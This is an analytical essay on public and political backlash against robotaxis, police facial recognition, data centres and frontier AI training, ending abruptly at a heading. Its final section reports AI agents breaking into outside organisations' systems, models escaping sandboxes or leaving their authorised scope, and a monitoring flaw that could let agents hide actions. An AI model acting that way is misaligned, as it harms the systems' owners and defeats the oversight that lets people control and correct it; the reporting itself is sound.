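On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee was looking down towards her phone and, according to the NTSB, looked up about a second before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph.

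The board named the employee's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber and the lack of federal safety standards. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019) quotes the board's chairman saying Uber "did not make safety the top priority".

Uber stopped its tests everywhere, and eight days after the crash Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Toyota and a few others briefly paused their tests. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept driving in the same suburbs and opened a paid taxi service there that December. Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh the same month and sold its driverless-car unit in 2020.

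The death frightened people. In surveys by AAA, the American motoring association, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent the following spring. It was still 61 per cent in early 2025. But a taxi company can grow for years by carrying the minority who are willing to ride. Pedestrians like Herzberg can't choose whether to share the streets with the cars, though they have mostly not organised against them.

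### How Cruise lost its permit

In August 2023 California regulators let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars got in the way of emergency crews.

On 2 October a hit-and-run driver struck a woman in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over while she was still underneath. The car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 mph before it stopped again, according to a document published by the California Public Utilities Commission. The woman survived with serious injuries.

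A human driver had started the accident, and Cruise might have kept its permit if it had been open about the dragging. The day after the accident, its staff met with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV said Cruise's staff did not show or mention the dragging, and that it learned of it from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the complete video several times, according to The Robot Report.

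Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm concluded that Cruise had tried to play the whole video, that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody from Cruise had told them about the dragging, although many employees knew. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) adds that the firm found a failure of leadership and an "us-versus-them" mentality. The firm interviewed 88 people and read over 200,000 documents, but it was not fully independent. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that its clients included Cruise and GM, and that its report left out GM's internal discussions.

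The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits indefinitely on 24 October. Within days, Cruise grounded its fleet nationwide, as Fortune (2023) reported. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing the cost of expanding and growing competition. The accident was probably not the only reason, because Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any comparable scandal. But Cruise lost more than a year of business while Waymo was expanding, which must have made it harder for GM to justify spending more.

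Waymo kept its permits throughout. California licenses each company separately, so officials could punish Cruise without deciding anything about driverless cars in general. People could also blame Cruise specifically for its conduct, and Waymo had a good record on the same streets. In 1937, there was no second company to keep passenger airships in service.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

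The most favourable safety figures come from Waymo itself. Its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. That is a 95 per cent reduction, from about 58 crashes to about three. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo produced some of its research with the reinsurance company Swiss Re and that the work has been peer-reviewed.

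An independent study also found that driverless cars crash less often, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, where there was little data.

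The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists two limits of the study. Waymo did not use freeways in those years, and 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Its cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash, although this affects only the injury figures. Deaths are harder to compare because there is only a little over one per 100 million miles on American roads, so even 271 million miles is too short a distance to show much. Waymo very likely crashes less than the average driver on the roads it uses. Its competitors do not publish their mileage, so nobody can tell whether this is true of them.

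Crash statistics also leave out much of what annoys people. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026, and that safety advocates consider the company's data incomplete. Waymo had recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and in January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. As the fleet grows, such events become more common even if the cars get safer per mile. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, though most were minor and the company's crash rate per mile was falling.

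### The fight over drivers' jobs

The strongest attempt to keep driverless taxis out of an American city has been a proposal in Minneapolis, where Waymo was testing cars but had not yet opened a service. Rogelberg (2026), in *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, linked it to general public concern, but the proposal's supporters talked mostly about work. They wanted to protect nearly 10,000 rideshare drivers, according to Mass Transit's *There's one more chance to speak on plan requiring human monitors*.

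On 1 October 2026 the Minneapolis City Council voted 7 to 6 to require every driverless taxi to carry a licensed person who has access to the controls and is paid at least the minimum wage. Waymo called this a de facto ban, which seems fair, since paying someone to sit in the car removes most of the saving from not having a driver. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the rule, calling it a "backdoor ban" (FOX 9, *St. Paul council authorizes driverless vehicle study, Minneapolis tries to override veto*). Supporters got seven of the nine votes needed to override him (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*). They told MPR News they would try again.

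Better software cannot resolve the objection that driverless taxis take work from drivers, because taking that work is part of their normal operation, much as the sonic boom was part of every supersonic flight. A campaign about jobs could therefore last longer than one about accidents, and it would not depend on another accident like Cruise's.

Many cities lack the power to act, however. San Diego's council asked for more safeguards in September 2026 after robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews several times, but the state issues the permits (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). New York State is harder for the companies because they need the legislature to change a law that requires a human driver. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing robotaxis outside New York City but withdrew the plan in February 2026 for lack of support.

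### Facial recognition and the police

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with a database, often of mugshots, and lists the most likely matches. In 2018 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs were wrong about up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women, but less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. Identifying people is a different task, but in 2019 the federal agency that tests identification software found that many of the 189 programs it examined falsely matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. The most accurate programs showed much smaller differences.

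*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) reported that in May 2019 the city became the first in America to forbid its police and other departments to use facial recognition, out of concern that new surveillance tools were too intrusive. The public did not yet know of any wrongful arrest linked to the technology. The city's police were not using it at the time, so they gave up little.

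The first known wrongful arrest based on facial recognition became public in June 2020. Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams that January because of a false match, and he spent 30 hours in jail. In 2023, another false match led them to arrest Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, while she was getting her daughters ready for school. *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a campaigner who says that nearly all the known victims of these arrests are Black. This fits the software's higher error rates for Black faces, but it also reflects where police used the software. Several of the early cases were in Detroit, where about three quarters of residents are Black.

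Three large companies stopped selling facial recognition to the police two weeks before Williams's case became public. They were responding to the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The murder was unrelated to facial recognition, just as mad cow disease was unrelated to GM crops. On 8 June 2020 IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition. Two days later Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its software, and in 2021 it extended the moratorium indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress passed a law governing it, and Congress has not passed one.

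These decisions had limited practical effect, because police had other suppliers. The best known is Clearview AI, which built its database by collecting billions of photographs from the internet. Oklahoma City's council approved the purchase of Clearview's software in July 2025, and Biometric Update's *Police policy on facial recognition use earns OK in Lawton* reports that the city of Lawton has written rules for using it.

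### How the bans weakened

About twenty American cities and counties followed San Francisco. Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans in 2020 and appear to have kept them. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, then allowed it again in July 2022, after a steep rise in murders. Virginia stopped its local police from using facial recognition in 2021, then allowed it with conditions the following year.

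San Francisco still has its ban, but the police have admitted to breaking it six times by asking neighbouring forces to run searches, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which let the police use cameras and drones with less oversight. The official ballot summary said this included cameras with facial recognition, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Mission Local (2024) that the 2019 ban would still apply.

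The wording can support either view. The San Francisco Administrative Code still makes it unlawful for any city department to use facial recognition, whatever else the chapter on surveillance allows. But Proposition E exempts police cameras and drones from that chapter, which contains the ban.

Oversight may weaken further. In July 2026 the city's Board of Supervisors considered a long bill with a clause that would reduce audits of surveillance technology from every year to every five years, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The board passed the bill 7 to 4, Mission Local (2026) reports.

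This happened because the politics of crime had changed, not because the city had a new mayor. London Breed held the office in both 2019 and 2024. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), which is strongly critical of the police, blames fears about crime that grew during the pandemic and notes that those politics have persisted even though crime has since fallen. Whenever crime rises, police can argue that the ban helps criminals escape, and most voters will never be victims of a false match. The ban on supersonic flight faced no such pressure for decades.

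Milwaukee's halt is even easier to reverse, because the police chief imposed it by a directive with no exit condition, which he or a successor can withdraw. In February 2026 residents testified for more than three hours at a hearing where the police revealed that they were still asking other agencies to run facial recognition searches for them. The department announced a voluntary moratorium the next day. Jannene (2026) notes in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology* that the city's police commission had been considering ordering one. The police union has already complained that the moratorium takes away a tool for solving violent crimes, according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*.

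Most of these bans cover only the police and other public bodies, so shops and landlords can still use the technology. New York City's council held hearings in March 2026 on two bills that would stop them (Our Town Downtown's *Council Push to Ban Biometric Data Collection by Stores, Landlords Underway*). Opposition to police surveillance has also spread to cameras that read licence plates. In October 2026 Tempe, the city where Herzberg died, banned its departments from using them, over its police chief's objections (FOX 10's *Tempe becomes first Arizona city to ban automated license plate reader cameras* (2026)).

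The European Union's AI Act, whose prohibitions took effect in February 2025, restricts private companies as well as the police. It forbids anyone to build a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting pictures from security cameras or the internet, as Clearview did. It also forbids police to use facial recognition to identify people in public places in real time, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Police can still search recorded footage after a crime, under stricter rules, which is the kind of search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams.

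## Moratoria on data centres in the United States

Data centres are the warehouses full of computers that train and run AI models. They serve nearly every use of AI, whereas the campaigns against driverless cars and facial recognition each target one. American governments have halted data centres more often than any other part of the AI industry. By July 2026, towns and counties had adopted over 100 moratoria, and legislators in more than 30 states had filed over 300 bills about data centres, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center* (2026).

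### What people object to

The best evidence of harm concerns electricity bills. Cornell University researchers studied four large power grids from 2020 to 2025 and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. They found that data centres had raised wholesale power prices, especially on grids that were already stretched, and that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. But a large customer can help pay for a network's fixed costs. The head of an electric cooperative in Callaway County, Missouri, expects rates to rise less with a proposed data centre than without it, KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026) reports. He stands to gain that customer, but his argument is plausible where the grid has spare capacity. Elsewhere,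 the effect on rates depends on who pays for the new lines and power stations.

Data centres vary widely in how much water they use. Some cool their computers by evaporating water, while others circulate the same water in a closed loop, which often takes more electricity. The concern about water is strongest for evaporative cooling in dry places and much weaker for closed loops. A commission in Fort Worth, Texas, recommended requiring closed loops.

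Neighbours can hear the noise from fans and generators for themselves, as people could with sonic booms. Any effect on health is less certain. The Fort Worth commission proposed a pilot study of low-frequency noise, which suggests that the city did not yet have good measurements. The loss of land is easy to see, since a single campus can cover hundreds of acres of farmland.

Air pollution from data centres comes mainly from gas turbines and backup diesel generators. Their exhaust damages people's lungs, but the harm from a particular site depends on its equipment and on who lives nearby. Mother Jones traces much of the national movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a data centre built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It also says that companies are more likely to build data centres in communities of colour, but gives no figures.

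Complaints about tax breaks are the easiest to verify, because governments publish the tax breaks they give. Since 2015, Texas has given large data centres 20-year exemptions from sales tax. A tax break loses the public money only if the project would have come without it, which is much harder to verify. Callaway County offered the developer Crusoe a partial exemption, and Crusoe says it will still pay almost $100 million over 25 years.

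### Pauses by state governors

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on 14 July 2026. Governor Hochul's order stops the state's environmental agency from deciding on discretionary permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, enough power for about 40,000 homes. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) explains that the order does not affect local permits, routine state approvals or applications that the agency had judged complete before 14 July. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing. Hochul said the pause would last up to a year, but under the order it lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes a study of data centres' environmental effects, so the state can meet the condition for ending the pause on its own.

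The legislature had passed a stricter moratorium in June, which would halt data centres of 20 megawatts or more for one year. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul issued her order instead of acting on the bill, and the law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, thought she would probably veto it by the end of the year. The bill had still not reached her by 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (2026).

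New York is also a small market for data centres. The New York and New Jersey region had 657 megawatts of capacity in operation at the end of 2025, compared with 11,275 in Virginia, according to Inside Climate News' *New York Becomes First State in the Nation to Pause New Hyperscale*.

Texas matters far more to AI companies. It has a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to CNN, as cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026). On 3 August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, stopped new large data centres from connecting to the state's grid and ordered an audit of their power use, environmental effects and tax breaks. In September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue them permits until the reviews were done.

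Critics quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (2026) said this halt left out most mid-size projects and had no clear timeline. Advocacy groups found in October that the agency's automated system was still approving construction permits. The agency then suspended 17 approvals and switched to paper applications. On 3 November Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had predicted that he would lift the pause right after the vote. Ten days later, Abbott's office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. Mesa (2026) notes in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that the grid operator did not plan to publish its full findings until 10 December. One official had imposed the halt and could lift it just as easily, as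 with the Milwaukee police chief's directive on facial recognition.

Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. She can replace Abbott's orders herself, but Republicans still control the state Senate, and most new laws would not take effect until September.

Other states may follow. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has pledged to pause large projects on her first day in office. Legislators there are drafting a moratorium that might last 18 months, and a few Democrats want an outright ban. Four legislators proposed a moratorium in July, but colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). One of the four now worries that the moratorium's new supporters, some of whom backed a huge data centre for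 Oracle and OpenAI, will weaken the rules that follow it. Georgia's governor-elect also campaigned for a pause, and Oregon has already paused some permits.

### City councils and ballots

City councils have mostly chosen short pauses while they write zoning rules. The examples below come from *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, CBS News, 2026) and *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (OUT FRONT Magazine, 2026).

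| City | What the council halted | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edmond, Oklahoma | Rezoning and building applications for data centres | Until 30 June 2027, after an extension |
| Memphis, Tennessee | New data centre development | 135 days from October 2026, after an 18-month version failed on a 6–6 tie |
| Marshalltown, Iowa | Data centre applications | Four months from August 2026 |
| Denton, Texas | Approval of new data centres | 90 days |
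| Aurora, Colorado | Review of new applications in much of the city | Until 30 September 2027, or until new land-use rules if they come first |

Boise, Idaho, placed a moratorium on "mega data centers" on 10 November, although nobody had applied to build one. A city loses little by doing this, just as San Francisco lost little by banning facial recognition when its police were not using it.

Voters have gone further than most councils. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and 40 of the results favoured limits. In *Data Center Doldrums*, the pollster Lundry (2026) counted 47 measures that day, with all but one result favouring limits. He found that the side that wanted limits took 73 per cent of about 260,000 votes.

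The measures differ a lot in what they do:

- Outright bans forbid data centres of any size. Alhambra, California, locked in its existing ban with 83 per cent of the vote. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists five Ohio towns that approved outright bans. Lundry found only four bans without a size limit in the whole country, so some of the five may have thresholds.
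- Size caps forbid only large facilities, usually those that draw more than 25 megawatts. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, passed caps of this kind. One Kansas measure uses water instead, and bans sites that need more than 100,000 gallons a day for ten years, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).
- Time-limited pauses, such as the 180-day moratoria in Maine, give a town time to write rules.
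- Advisory votes bind nobody. They produced the largest majorities, at 81 per cent on average.

Other measures applied to a particular project or required voters to approve large ones. According to the National Law Review (2026), the 25-megawatt threshold roughly separates what people consider a normal data centre from the giant campuses built for AI and cloud computing. Critics say the threshold has no clear technical basis and relies on outdated figures for the average facility's size.

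The one exception on 3 November was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for independent reviews and public hearings by 325 to 105. The rule would have applied to large industrial projects in general, but not to the data centre already approved there, and the ballot did not use the words "data center". Greenwood (2026), in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*, reports that the mayor, who opposed the rule, objected to treating the result as a simple vote on data centres.

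The industry had a clearer success on 1 December, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds to finance a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day pause on 8 December, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on a 25-megawatt ban on 15 December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). In January, voters in Coweta County, Georgia, will decide whether to overturn the rezoning for a $17 billion campus and ban all other data centres.

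Courts may strike down some of these bans. Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) argues that a permanent local ban would almost certainly fail, because a town can't completely exclude a legal use of land. This is one reason councils prefer moratoria. Courts have made few decisions so far, and the law differs from state to state.

### The federal bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act. The bill would stop construction of new AI data centres across the country until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and keep data centres from raising utility bills or damaging the environment. It would also restrict exports of computing hardware to countries without similar laws, which would make it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

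Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it after the Democrats take control, but President Trump strongly supports data centres and could veto it.

The bill's moratorium would be much harder to end than New York's. Hochul's ends when one department finishes a study, but Congress would have to agree on AI safety, labour and energy before the bill's could. The bill also aims to make AI safer, whereas New York and Texas could resolve every concern named in their orders without anyone making AI models safer.

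*How Data Centers Can Survive Future Elections*, by the columnist Rosado (2026), describes two narrower proposals that would leave construction legal. One would make utilities collect money from developers before building starts, and the other would deny federal funds to data centres that lack state and local approval.

### Whether voters oppose AI or the building next door

Opposition to data centres is broad and has grown quickly. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, 63 per cent of voters opposed building them "in or near their community", up 21 points since the firm last asked. An NBC exit poll in November found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new one in their community. Both polls asked about building nearby, and someone who opposes that may still use AI every day.

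In the same NBC poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so it is unclear how many were thinking of AI.

Lundry argues that voters were angry about the cost of living, and that data centres were the most visible part of it. Polling only partly supports him. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, researchers asked opponents of data centres to explain why in their own words. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life, 13 per cent distrust of AI or its makers, and only 10 per cent utility costs. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that a Harvard poll in April also suggested people cared more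 about changes to life in their community than about electricity prices.

Still, opinions about AI clearly play some part. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and those voters opposed a data centre in their community. Voters who expected AI to help society were more open to one. This is only a correlation, and distrust of large companies could produce both pessimism about AI and opposition to data centres. Most likely, people object mainly to local harms, and those who dislike AI see little reason to put up with them. If so, cleaner and quieter data centres would win over some opponents, but fewer than the industry hopes.

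### The industry's case and the residents' case

The industry says that data centres bring skilled jobs and tax revenue, and that false information has increased opposition. After the elections, its advocacy group Infrastructure for America published a "Good Actor Pledge", in which companies promise to cover their own power costs, use little water and be open about their plans. According to WVXU's *Ohio's midterm elections pushed back on data centers* (2026), one trade association hopes to persuade Ohio towns to lift their bans and has hinted that companies could go to other states. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union opposed New York's pause because its members build these facilities.

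Residents answer that they bear the noise and the costs while the benefits go elsewhere, and that companies have often made officials sign confidentiality agreements. Voluntary pledges do little to address these complaints. Binding contracts are more convincing. The data centre company CoreWeave, for example, signed a 20-year agreement with Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to cap its water use. The industry also has a better case where it can show that a project lowers other people's taxes or bills. Its jobs argument is weaker, because a data centre employs many people during construction but relatively few afterwards.

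### How far the halts slow AI

Most of these halts spare projects that already have approval. Many states protect a developer's "vested rights", so a new rule can't cancel a permit the developer already has. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites figures from the research firm Modo Energy showing that Texas has about 25 gigawatts of data centres under construction and another 4.6 gigawatts with permits. A further 90 gigawatts have only been announced or are in grid studies. A moratorium on new permits would therefore mainly affect those 90 gigawatts. Companies would probably never have built all of that anyway, since developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, about five times its peak demand.

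Developers can also avoid a halt by moving, applying early or designing smaller projects. Aurora left its undeveloped eastern land open to data centres, and Microsoft filed an application hours before the city's moratorium took effect. In New York, a company can design a project to draw just under 50 megawatts. A halt in one town does the industry little harm when another town wants the revenue, but moving gets harder as more states adopt limits.

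Some developers abandon their projects, as Vantage did with a 500-megawatt data centre in Aurora on the day of the council's vote. The best-known national tally comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs. It estimated that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and $98 billion in the next three months. These figures predate most of the halts described here, and they overstate the loss to AI because they include delayed projects, many of which companies may still build.

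The halts can benefit companies that already own data centres. The National Law Review notes that working and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because new limits protect them from competition. AI companies that rent computing power would pay more for it. Investors were alarmed at first, and CoreWeave's shares fell by almost 19 per cent in the days after Hinojosa's victory. Energy specialists at the University of Texas expect construction in the state to continue under closer scrutiny. So far, the halts have probably made AI computing somewhat more expensive and changed where companies build data centres. The effect could be larger from about 2028 if Texas and several other big states stop issuing new permits for a long time.

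## Frontier AI after the agent incidents of 2026

The data-centre moratoria restrict the buildings AI companies need, but not which models the companies train. In the summer of 2026, many more people began calling for limits on training after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser. The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the work of training them, and it is far from settled.

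### The incidents

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how, within a few months, agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on outside systems. In several cases the companies had only meant to test the agents. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated it and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

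The break-in only partly fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and had an identifiable victim, but there was nothing to film and nobody is known to have been hurt. The news also came out in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The break-in had signal value, in Kasperson and colleagues' sense, because a company that takes several days to find out what its own agents have done does not seem to understand its technology.

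### What the companies stopped

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, then halted some of their own work. Most of these halts affect one of two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

| Company and date | What it halted | Condition for ending the halt | State in early December 2026 |
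| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Some reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | No public test known | Large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | No public test known | Environments paused for several weeks; evaluations unclear |
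| OpenAI, 20 September | Training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | OpenAI's confidence in new safeguards | Ended on 1 October |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | Planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | No public test known | Unclear |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, moved from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | In force |
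| Anthropic, announced 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Better detection of misuse | In force |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the August halt at OpenAI followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The company's account, *Path to Astra*, gives the date the largest run restarted. The September halt followed another escape, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

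OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It then resumed training with internet access blocked, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. Boeing had also fixed specific faults in the 737 MAX, but it had to satisfy the FAA, whereas OpenAI decided for itself whether its fixes were sufficient.

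On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal safeguards earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, in addition to dozens it had already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. If the improvements fall short in January, Anthropic will postpone pretraining again, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue in the meantime.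 Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) therefore overstates the delay by describing Anthropic as halting development of its most advanced models.

Other companies kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and Amazon introduced a large new model on 1 December. Biologists everywhere had put off the same gene-splicing experiments in 1974, but in 2026 each AI company made its own decision about halting, and a rival that kept training could hope to gain from another company's halt.

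### Whether the incidents changed public opinion

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, all with different wording.

| Poll | Question, in short | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fox News, 23–26 January | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
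| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Should US AI companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Should US AI companies stop or slow down until their safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace or move faster? | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
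| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |

Only the Fox poll, taken in January, came before the July break-in, and no pollster seems to have asked the same question both before and after it. In January, few people had heard of an agent breaking into anything, but a majority of voters in both parties already thought AI was moving too quickly.

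Concern may have grown since then, but mostly among Democrats. In both the Fox and AP-NORC polls, 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Among Democrats, it was 64 per cent in the Fox poll and 76 per cent in the AP-NORC poll. The polls used different wording and interviewed different groups, so the comparison is rough. If the difference is real, the election campaign could explain it just as well as the incidents, because Democratic candidates were attacking President Trump for resisting regulation. An alarming event would more likely have raised concern in both parties.

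Support for a halt also depends heavily on how the question is worded. Quinnipiac's question mentioned evaluating safety, which gives people a reason to choose caution, and 30 per cent said companies should stop. CBS's question gave no such reason, and 12 per cent said they should stop. In both polls, more people wanted to slow down than to stop.

None of the five questions asked whether Americans would still want their companies to slow down if China's did not. In the 1950s polls on nuclear testing, the result depended on whether the other side would stop too. Support for slowing AI could be weaker than it looks once opponents bring up China, though the AP-NORC survey gives some reason to doubt this. About 8 in 10 adults in that survey said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but slightly under half said the same about competing with China,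 according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

People also have different reasons for wanting AI to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited in NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026), 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job, which better security at OpenAI would not prevent.

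Neither party had won the public's trust on AI before the November elections. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. Only 31 per cent approved of how Trump was handling AI.

### The call to slow down and the White House accord

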